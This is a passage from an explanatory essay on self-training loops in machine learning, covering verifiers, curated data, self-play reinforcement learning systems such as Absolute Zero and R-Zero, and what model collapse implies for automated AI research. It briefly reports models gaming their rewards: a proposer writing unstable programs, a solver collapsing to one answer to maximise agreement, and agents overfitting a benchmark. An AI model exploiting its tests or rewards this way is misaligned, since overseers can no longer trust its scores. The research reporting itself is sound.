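Over many rounds, a verifier's knowledge replaces the original data as the main influence on the model. Yi and colleagues proved this for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of coefficients. Their verifier has its own values for the coefficients, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts an example only if the answer is reasonably close to what those values predict. The first model is fitted to real data, and each later model trains only on accepted examples from the one before.

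In the first round, filtering removes examples that reflect chance errors in the first fit, which makes the estimate less noisy, but it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's centre. If the verifier is nearly right and the batch is large, the new model is better than the one trained on real data.

Each later round shrinks the model's remaining distance to the verifier's centre by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If the batches keep growing, this noise vanishes and the model converges to the centre, whether or not the centre is right. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. Without a verifier, later rounds only add sampling noise, which larger batches can limit, but they cannot improve on the first fit.

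In the long run, the squared error equals the squared distance between the verifier's centre and the truth. For example, fitting eight coefficients to 100 observations gives a squared error of about 0.08 if the inputs and the noise each have a variance of 1. A verifier improves on that permanently only if its centre is within about 0.28 of the truth. A verifier centred farther away may help for a few rounds and then do harm. A skewed source of outside data has the same effect.

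Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau in trained networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the tenth scored most realistic by a verifier network trained to distinguish real digits from synthetic ones. With the best verifier, the generator's FID (lower is better) fell to 21.2, while retraining without a verifier made its FID much worse. A generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits scored 17.6.

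That verifier had been trained on the same 60,000 real digits. The loop gained much of what can be learned from those digits, but less than direct training did. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, performance plateaued earlier or declined. This kind of verifier passes outside information to the loop through its accept-or-reject decisions, and it can pass on only what it has learned.

Yi and colleagues also had to guard against loss of variety, so they selected the top tenth of samples for each digit separately. Otherwise, the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated. Even so, the verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the forms that were harder to generate.

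### When people choose the best output

People also act as verifiers when they choose which outputs to publish. An image service may offer four pictures for each request, and the user keeps one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the next model trains on the chosen pictures. Each picture has a reward R, and the chance of choosing it from a set is proportional to e^R.

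If users choose from a very large set, each round multiplies a picture's frequency by e^R, where R is its reward, and then rescales all the frequencies to add up to 1. Selection acts the same way on a population in which each type leaves e^R offspring. Small differences in reward compound, so a picture with a reward 0.1 above another's gains about 10% on it per round, and the ratio of their frequencies grows 148-fold over 50 rounds.

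The average of e^R, where R is the reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so progress depends on variety among the outputs and also uses it up. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop with no outside data converges to the highest-reward outputs the first model could already produce, while everything with a lower reward disappears. The loop never produces anything better because their model of curation has no source of new variants.

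They tested this on CIFAR-10 by generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the generator ended up producing almost only planes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal, even though the reward wasn't designed to favor any class. When real images made up two thirds of the training set, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose.

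Ferbach and colleagues also give an outside share that guarantees stability. When users choose one of K pictures, a round can multiply a picture's frequency by at most K. In the terms used here, the guarantee requires

r > 1 − 1/K

This is the earlier threshold for a self-reinforcing bias, b/(1 + b), with 1 + b = K. The threshold is 50% for a choice between two pictures and 75% for a choice among four. With a choice among four, an 80% share of outside data ensures that no picture becomes more than four times as common as in the source. The threshold is for the worst case, so a smaller share can be enough. If each CIFAR-10 image won a choice among 20, as seems likely judging by the numbers, the threshold would be 95%, but two thirds was enough.

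The theory assumes that preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences also shift as they see more of the model's output. The loop can then drift in what it selects for as well as lose diversity, and real data again help to stabilise it.

### What filtering alone cannot teach

A verifier that recognises every right answer still has nothing to accept when the model produces only wrong ones. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) made this point precisely in *Escaping Collapse* and asked how little outside help would be enough.

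In their procedure, the model answers each question several times, and a perfect verifier keeps a correct answer if there is one. An outside source then answers the questions the model failed. The source may be poor, and nobody checks its answers, but at least a fraction β of them must be correct in every round. The next model trains on the verified answers, the outside answers and everything from earlier rounds.

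The loop converges to a model that answers almost every question correctly, however small β is. Each round, the source answers some of the remaining questions correctly, and the model can then reproduce those answers often enough for the verifier to find them. These correct answers accumulate, while wrong ones do not. The share of questions that the model has no reliable chance of answering correctly is multiplied by at most 1 − β each round.

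For example, suppose the goal is 99% accuracy on 7,000 questions and a tenth of the outside answers are right. With the weight Amin and colleagues suggest for those answers, the theorem guarantees success after 74 rounds with 175 attempts per question. If only a hundredth are right, it takes 731 rounds. The guarantee fails if β is zero or there are no outside answers, because a first model that is always wrong about a question would then stay wrong.

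The theorem assumes a learner that can reproduce its training data exactly, including answers with very little weight. Amin and colleagues expect a real learner to need some minimum amount of outside data.

They tried the procedure on Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and short Python exercises. The table shows the results after five rounds. The mathematics column is for new problems, and the Python columns are for the 374 exercises in the training set.

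| Training data | Mathematics, right | Python, right on one try | Python, solved within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Its own output, unchecked | 15.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Its own output, checked | 37.1% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Checked output plus weak outside answers | 44.6% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

The Python columns show that checking and outside answers had different effects. Checking nearly tripled the model's chance of solving an exercise on one try, but did not increase the number of exercises it could solve within 32 tries. The model became more reliable on exercises it could already sometimes solve. Adding the outside answers extended the range of exercises it could solve.

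The "outside" answers in this experiment came from a copy of the starting model. It spent a fixed total number of attempts on the problems the trained model had failed, so it could try each one many more times as fewer remained. In the runs shown, it passed on any correct answers it found. The gain therefore came from extra search and an answer key, without new human solutions. This suggests that an old model and a reliable verifier can sometimes replace outside data, provided the old model still has some chance of producing the answer. On new Python exercises, however, the extra answers raised accuracy only to 32.8%, from 32.0% with checking alone.

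### Selecting for truth and selecting for agreement

A proof checker applies a standard that is independent of the models. When no such standard is available, developers may use agreement instead, keeping the answer that most samples or most models give.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a loop keeps whichever one wins a vote among three samples. If the right answer has frequency x, it wins with probability 3x² − 2x³. Starting from 60%, its frequency rises to 65%, then 72%, and reaches 97% after five generations. Starting from 40%, it falls to 3% in the same time. The vote amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it corrects a mistake when most samples are right but entrenches it when most are wrong.

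Gilestro simulated the difference with a population of 60 agents over 80 generations. Each agent had twelve genes, and the value of one gene depended on the others, so the population could get stuck on mediocre combinations. When selection used each agent's true quality, along with recombination and a rule that preserved diversity, the population came close to the best possible combination. When selection used only agreement with other agents, the population settled on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that this version was bound to fail because rewarding agreement produces agreement. The simulation therefore illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is among real models.

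He concludes that real data both restore variety lost to drift and provide the standard for selection, two functions that discussions of model collapse treat as one. A verifier can replace real data as the source of that standard only if its own standard comes from outside the loop.

Riis reaches a related conclusion about public text. His agents predict each word from a short stretch of preceding words, but they can look several words ahead before choosing what to write. Under "descriptive publication", they publish whatever they generate, and the text loses every pattern longer than their short context, until looking ahead no longer changes what they write. Under "normative publication", only text that meets a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty gets published, and longer patterns persist if the standard requires them.

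In a five-symbol example, Riis measured how much structure the text held beyond a three-symbol context. This fell to zero under descriptive publication and settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under normative publication. However, the heading of the same figure gives a final value of 0.109, so the result is better evidence that structure survives than of how much survives. Riis does not claim that language models behave exactly like these simple agents, and his proof covers standards that favour good text gradually, not ones with a sharp cut-off.

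Even a good selection standard can remove something useful. Riis points out that publishing only successful results helps later models imitate finished proofs and working programs, but leaves out the failed attempts that show how to search for a proof or program. In his test on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, selecting text that the model could continue without reaching unfamiliar contexts also made the writing more repetitive.

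### Lost variants and biased checks

A verifier can bring back a lost answer only if the model still produces it sometimes, and the rarer the answer, the more attempts this takes. The odds are the same as for finding an equally rare item among outside samples, so an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts to recover with 95% probability. Making that many attempts takes little compute if the answer is a short program that a computer can test. If people have to judge each attempt, it may cost more than collecting outside data.

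Checking for correctness also doesn't stop drift among right answers. If a problem has two valid solutions and the verifier accepts both, their relative frequencies still change by chance, and the relevant sample size is the number of accepted solutions. A loop that generates 2,000 solutions per generation and keeps the 200 that work loses half of the diversity among them in about 139 generations, compared with about 1,386 if it could keep all 2,000. A strict verifier can therefore speed up the loss of variety while improving accuracy. Keeping old accepted answers would slow this loss, as it does in any loop.

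A verifier's bias does more damage than this. Suppose it accepts one valid method 20% less often than the others, perhaps because the method is unfamiliar. If that method starts at 10% of the output, it falls to about 1% in ten generations, however many samples the loop uses. Outside data can keep it from disappearing, but if outside data make up 5% of each training set and the method appears in 10% of them, it settles at only about 2% of the output. Bringing it back near 10% requires a much larger share of outside data or a less biased verifier.

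## Self-improving language models and what enters them from outside

Developers now train language models on their own attempts at problems, using a program to decide which attempts succeeded. In some recent systems the model also writes the problems, and the papers' titles advertise "zero data", meaning that no person wrote the training problems or answers. Other things still enter these loops from outside, and experiments that add or remove them are the closest tests we have of how much outside data a current language model needs.

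### One round of training on checked attempts

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a method that requires a set of tasks with correct answers but does not require worked solutions.

1. The developer picks a task with a checkable result, such as a maths problem with a known answer.
2. The model makes several attempts, often 8 or 16, and writes out its own reasoning each time.
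3. A checker looks at the final result and gives a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
4. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so.

A common version of the last step, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each fail gets a weight of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

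### Four things that can come from outside

The current model writes the attempts, so they are inherited samples. Outside information can enter through the tasks, the right answers, the check on whether a task makes sense, and the knowledge the model had before the loop began.

Three systems differ in what they take from outside the model. Absolute Zero has the model generate the tasks and uses Python for the checking. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) replaces Python with a vote among the model's own answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes R-Few, which adds a few thousand human examples to R-Zero.

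| Input | Usual method | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | R-Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Tasks | People | The model, from one seed program | The model | The model and people |
| Test of whether a task makes sense | People | Python | The model's votes | The model's votes |
| Right answers | People or a program | Python | The model's votes | The model's votes and people |

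The output of a Python program is outside data even when the model wrote the program, because it comes from running the code and not from the model's prediction of the result. But the model selects which programs to run, so the output can correct its wrong answers but can't introduce subjects it never writes programs about.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

A result with probability q carries log(1/q) bits of information, with the logarithm taken to base 2. If the model passes a task with probability p, the average over passes and fails is

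p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p))

This is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when p is a half.

| Pass rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

When a model passes a task 1% of the time, each success provides 6.6 bits of information, but 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Systems that write their own tasks therefore aim for medium difficulty.

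Ordinary text carries far more information than a reward does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits from one token early in pretraining, and at most a few bits once pretraining is well under way. A model gains at most one bit from the reward for a 2,000-token attempt, but it could gain thousands from 2,000 tokens of new human text.

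The total can be small. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 71%. Their settings give 128 scored attempts per step for up to 700 steps, so the rewards carried at most 89,600 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The limit rises to about 100 kilobytes if we include the attempts used to measure how hard each proposed task was.

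*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the continuing success of such training as puzzling in light of this kind of calculation. The training probably works partly because the model already has most of what it needs. Picking the best of a thousand strategies learned in pretraining takes only about ten bits, whereas learning a thousand unfamiliar facts takes many more. If so, a few kilobytes of rewards can greatly improve a model's reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for text in restoring knowledge the loop has lost.

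The bound also shows that when a loop rewards a model based on the model's own votes, the reward carries no outside information, whatever the pass rate. Anyone with a copy of the model could compute the outcome of those votes. The reward can still help, because the most common of ten answers is often better than a single answer, but the gain comes from knowledge the model already had.

### Absolute Zero: the model asks and Python answers

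In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model usually receives two of these and must infer the third. When the program is missing, it receives several input-output pairs and a short description.

To propose a new task, the model looks at some of its earlier ones and writes something different. Python runs the task's program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs. The model then tries the task several times. Its reward for proposing the task is the share of attempts that failed, or zero if they all failed. The model then solves a batch of accepted tasks, Python checks the answers, and training updates the model as both proposer and solver. People supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could start without it.

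A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. The Qwen model's maths score rose by 15 points, although the loop trained only on code.

"Zero data" training worked best on models that had already learned the most from pretraining. The code model gained 5.7 points with three billion parameters, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest version stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones continued to improve. Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model for this purpose, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

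The model and its data change at every step of this loop, so 200 steps are 200 generations by the definition used so far. That count is hard to compare with the five or ten generations of most collapse experiments, because each step changes the model very little.

### R-Zero: the model asks and then votes

R-Zero makes two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger first trains to write questions that split the Solver's answers, with a penalty for similar questions in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. A question is kept if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the most common one. The Solver then trains for 15 steps on the kept questions, using the most common answer as the label whether or not it is correct.

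The table gives the average scores on maths tests.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Larger models peaked later, but all three declined after their peaks. None fell back to its starting score within the four rounds, so they lost only part of what they had gained.

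Huang and colleagues point to the labels the Solver learned from as a possible cause. They took 200 questions from each of the largest model's first three rounds and checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. As the questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

The timing does not fit this explanation very well, because the largest model's score was still rising while its labels got worse. Wrong labels may take time to do harm, or something else may have caused the drop.

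In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to repetition. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. The Challenger can therefore reuse types of question that worked in earlier rounds, or pose the same calculation about chickens and rabbits in one question and cars and wheels in another. Li and colleagues kept a memory of all past questions, translated each question into a short program that solves it, and penalised the Challenger when a new program resembled the old ones. They also drew 30% of the Solver's training data from earlier questions.

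With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. The labels still came from the model's votes, so bad labels cannot be the whole reason R-Zero stopped improving so early. But the loop now had some outside help from two other pretrained models, which wrote the programs and measured how similar the programs were. Five rounds are also too few to show whether the changes prevented the decline or only delayed it.

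Other loops that label their own data level off at about the same point. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report that three rounds of a different method raised two maths models' scores from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or lowered the scores. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared many rewards computed from a model's own output and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, however the researchers tuned the training. These rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps as long as its confident answers tend to be right.

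### Adding a few thousand human examples

R-Few draws its human examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. One version uses a random 1% of them, about 2,300, and the other uses 5%, about 11,600. The Challenger receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The Solver trains on human and synthetic questions that are of medium difficulty for it, and the human questions count double.

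The scores are averages over nine tests of maths and general reasoning, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Training | Human examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

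Scores rise by about 1.5 points with the first 2,300 examples and by about as much or less with the next 9,300. The first gain may not come from the examples alone, because R-Few also gives the Challenger a warm-up and changes how the Solver's questions are chosen. Leaving out either of these lowered the larger model's maths score by 1.9 points, more than half of its lead over R-Zero in maths. The comparison between 1% and 5% is cleaner, since only the amount of human data differs. Five times as many examples added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

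These percentages are shares of WebInstruct, not of the loop's training data, so they are not outside shares in the sense used here. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of human examples or their share matters. Human data may both keep a loop from degenerating and teach the model directly, as in ordinary training, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. If drift were the only problem, a few dozen examples per generation would be plenty.

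The questions themselves provide better evidence of a stabilising effect. Yu and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct word pairs. In R-Zero this count fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, which adds word pairs without adding ideas. In R-Few both variety and length stayed steady. Human examples from one subject also tended to help most in that subject, which fits the earlier finding that real data protect against degeneration in the areas they cover.

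A very small set of examples can widen the range of questions a model writes. Yu, Mou and colleagues had models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds they contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. Guided by 175 seed instructions, the best method produced the equivalent of 29, more than the 20 in the seed instructions themselves. The experiment covered a single round of writing with no training, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last.

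Outside text can replace human questions. SPICE, which Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, writes questions about documents from a large collection and takes the answers from the same documents. Its reported averages were 51.4 and 55.4 for the two model sizes, close to R-Few's. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without human questions or answers and relies on a search environment. Neither loop is closed, because people wrote the documents.

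### Checked tasks and checked answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject faulty tasks and to mark answers. Pu and colleagues separated these two uses in a similar loop with only one kind of task, predicting what a program prints. They scored the solver's answers either with Python or by how many of the other attempts agreed, and they ran the loop with and without the task filter. They repeated the test in a tiny made-up language in which every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number.

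| Score for answers | Filter on tasks | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Python or interpreter | on | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| Python or interpreter | off | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | off | under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, scoring answers by agreement worked almost as well as real marking, probably because a well-defined program has one right output, so good attempts tend to agree while mistakes differ from each other. With the filter off, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. The agreement score then reached its maximum, and training no longer corrected the solver's mistakes.

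Marking by Python did not keep the unfiltered loop from degenerating either. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays decimals, so there was no stable answer to learn. This could not happen in the made-up language, where the properly marked loops stayed near their starting accuracy.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. As sources of outside data, though, the two are the same kind of input, because the filter also gets its information from running programs. A loop scored by agreement still needed Python to filter its tasks. With no filter and agreement as the score, adding outside information to the proposer's reward, in the form of Python's true answers, made the loop collapse faster. The proposer then wrote cleaner tasks, and the solver reached its false consensus on them sooner.

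They also let some faulty tasks through. When the filter admitted 5% of the programs that had failed the check, agreement and correctness began to diverge in training, but test accuracy stayed at 67%. Accuracy was 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, and under 1% when it admitted 40%. A developer watching only the test scores would have noticed little until the loop was close to failing. In another run, they loosened the filter to 5% after 150 steps, and accuracy at step 500 was 48%, against 69% with the strict filter. Admitting 5% had not lowered test accuracy in the first test, so single runs may vary a good deal.

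A checker can prevent collapse, but even the strictly filtered loop ran out of new material and plateaued. It learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, but did not test this.

A proof checker should avoid some of these problems, since a formal proof either passes or fails and the result is the same on every run. But it would not stop a proposer from writing trivial or repetitive theorems. Pu and colleagues tested only programs, so we can only infer how a proof-checked loop compares.

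When no program can check an answer, a model usually has to judge it. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended text, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver. Such judges are easy to mislead. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. The models chose the right answer 36% to 54% of the time, which is about chance or worse. With written criteria, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. A page of criteria written by people may be among the cheapest outside data a developer can buy.

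### Whether the solutions narrow

A self-training loop may generate a narrower range of questions, and it may also give less varied answers to the same questions. The range of questions clearly narrows in R-Zero, but the evidence on answer variety is less direct.

There is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose a model solves a problem by one right method 30% of the time, by another right method 3% of the time, and fails otherwise. The average push that training gives to a method's score is proportional to

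p × (reward − average reward)

where p is the method's current frequency. Both methods earn the same reward, but the common one turns up in ten times as many attempts and gets ten times the push. If we follow this until the model succeeds 99% of the time, the second method has fallen from 3% to 0.8% of attempts. Keeping all the right answers and copying them faithfully would instead have left it at 9%. So this kind of training can have a learner bias against rare methods even when the checker is perfect, and a larger number of attempts does not remove it.

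This calculation assumes that training can adjust each method separately. In a real network the methods share weights, so improving one may improve the other. Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model, as in Pu's and R-Few's training. The penalty pulls the model back towards what it learned from human text, much as restarting from the base model did in the OPT-125m experiments.

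Experiments have found narrowing. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a "self-improvement reversal", in which models solved more problems on the first try but produced less varied output and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that performance rose and then collapsed when training continued on a fixed set of tasks, and lists variety and exploration among the things self-improvement damaged in earlier studies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, mentions conversations between copies of a model that drift towards the same few states whatever the topic. Amin and colleagues' results on Python exercises fit this pattern, since checking made the model more reliable without extending the range of exercises it could solve.

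However, Absolute Zero made large gains in maths after training only on code, which is hard to explain if the model merely becomes more rigid. R-Diverse shows that rewarding variety can keep a loop improving for longer. In Amin and colleagues' test, adding outside answers extended the range of exercises the model could solve. It therefore seems that developers can counter narrowing, though each of these cases relied partly on something besides the model's own votes.

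The headline scores are not enough to determine how strong the tendency is. Absolute Zero's tests and most of R-Diverse's scored one answer per problem, and the rest of R-Diverse's averaged the scores of 32 answers. A model that has lost every method but its best one would do well on such tests. To detect the loss, researchers would have to track how many problems each generation can solve in many tries, and by how many different methods. The models here also have at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current systems. Both Absolute Zero and R-Zero found that larger models improved for longer, so we can't predict when a frontier model would peak from the round at which a small one does.

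## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Sceptics reply that this is a self-training loop and will degenerate, as loops with no outside data do.

1. Automated AI research is a self-training loop.
2. As people withdraw from the loop, little outside data enters it.
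3. Loops with little outside data degenerate.
4. Progress therefore stalls.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives the most formal version of this argument. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) repeats it for a popular audience and calls collapse the most likely outcome of self-training. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that collapse would hold back even a system that understood itself perfectly, because the damage is in the data, not the system's design.

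In Zenil's model, each generation learns from a mix of outside data and the current model's output, with outside data making up a fraction r. If r is zero, the model is expected to lose variety in every generation. If r falls towards zero over time, the outside data corrects the model less and less, and the model's average wanders at random. If r stays above some fixed positive level, a model that can represent any distribution converges on the true one.

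Zenil argues that the usual accounts of a technological singularity imply that r goes to zero, because they describe systems that need less and less input from people or the environment. He says his theorems do not show that every form of self-improvement collapses. Some popular accounts omitted that qualification. Web Directions, which runs training for designers and engineers, quotes a blog post claiming that the paper proves self-improvement is mathematically impossible, and replies that the fault lies in the assumptions.

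### When a vanishing share does harm

Zenil's second result follows from one equation. Let d be the gap between the model's average and the true one. Then

d_{t+1} = (1 − r_t) · d_t + noise

If each sample has a variance of 1 and r changes slowly, the expected squared gap stays close to 1/(2m). As in the migration formula, the share affects the gap only through the outside count m.

Zenil keeps the noise the same in every generation, which amounts to keeping the training set size n fixed. If the share of outside data then falls to zero, so does the number of outside examples. The table compares this with a loop whose training set grows. In both cases, the outside share at generation t is 1/√t.

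| Generation | Outside share | Outside count if n stays at 1,000 | Squared error | Outside count if n is 1,000 × t | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.00005% |

The share of outside data approaches zero in both loops, but only the loop with a fixed training set gets worse. A share that approaches zero is not enough to make an unbiased loop collapse, as the theorems of Bakshi and Chakraborty and of Turgeman and Tirer also imply.

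If the share of outside data shrinks toward zero, a learner whose bias multiplies gaps eventually degenerates. Most networks trained in experiments so far looked biased, so Zenil's conclusion may hold for them even though his proof relies on noise.

He also argues that a closed loop cannot become more intelligent because, by the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. But the inequality limits what a model could in principle know about the distribution of human data, which is different from what the model can do. A proof adds no information to its axioms in this sense, yet a mathematician who has the proof can do things she could not do before. Matching human text is also an odd goal for a system meant to surpass the people who wrote it.

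### Designing models and supplying their data

Automated research may involve two loops. In the first, models write text or solutions that later models train on. In the second, models help design the next model, for example by improving the training code or the way it runs on chips. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller one and had saved researchers several weeks. Only the first loop is a self-training loop in the sense used so far. A company could automate all its design work and still train every new model on the same human text.

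The design loop mostly passes on code, which computers copy exactly, so a better training algorithm stored in a file does not degrade over generations. A later model might lose the ability to invent that algorithm but could still read and run it.

The design loop also receives outside data from each experiment. A model can propose a change to the training code, but the result comes from running the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that work this way. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by running candidate programs and scoring them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and each new version is kept or dropped based on its scores on programming tests. Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and measures the result.

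Zenil's own definition of outside signal covers these cases, since it includes simulator outcomes and outputs checked by an external verifier. When he argues that r goes to zero, he therefore treats independence from people as independence from the environment. A laboratory with no human researchers could run more experiments than any laboratory does today.

He answers that verifiers work only where they are perfect, as in board games. Elsewhere, he argues, a learned verifier will itself degenerate, and a model will learn to exploit a fixed test. But a verifier doesn't have to be perfect, since Feng and colleagues' verifier could accept about half of the wrong answers and still help. He is right to worry about models exploiting a test, though, because a loop converges on whatever its verifier rewards.

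As a remedy, Zenil proposes combining neural networks with a search over programs. One method he favours runs huge numbers of very small programs and counts how often each output appears. The outputs come from running the programs, so they are another source of outside data.

### What experiments can supply

If a self-training loop gets its outside data from experiments, compute and time limit the supply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the data began in January 2025. The company's supply of compute also grew over that period, so the agents do not account for the whole increase.

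The same report describes a small natural experiment from August, when new security rules restricted work on Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. Over the following week, the number of chips researchers used for this class of model fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting for compute.

More ideas do not help much when there is too little compute to test them. Suppose repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of σ because of random starting conditions, and a proposed change improves the average result by δ. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to half of δ takes about 8(σ/δ)² runs of each version. That is 8 runs of each if the improvement is as large as σ, and 800 if it is a tenth as large.

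Testing many weak ideas also lets through many useless ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 10 help, and the test passes 80% of the helpful changes and 2.5% of the useless ones. On average, about 8 helpful changes and 25 useless ones would pass.

| | Helpful changes left | Useless changes left |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 |
| After one test | 8 | 25 |
| After a second, independent test | 6.4 | 0.6 |

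After one test, three quarters of the accepted changes are useless. A second test removes nearly all of the useless ones and requires only 33 more comparisons, but it must be independent. If the agents keep tuning their changes to the same benchmark, a change can pass repeatedly by fitting that benchmark's peculiarities. The benchmark is still outside data, but its scores are no longer a good indication of performance on anything else.

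Small experiments can mislead, much as a skewed source of outside data pulls a self-training loop towards the wrong frequencies. They take little compute, but they measure what works in small models. If a method helps small models but harms large ones, running ten thousand small experiments will only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

### How much of the research agents already do

People still supply much of the outside information in automated AI research. In OpenAI's September report, agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning, and people set priorities and judged the results.

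That dependence is shrinking. OpenAI published new estimates in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises.

| Human time the task would take | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

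The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents are already valuable and that researchers would not trade most of their compute for them.

### Weak checks on taste and safety

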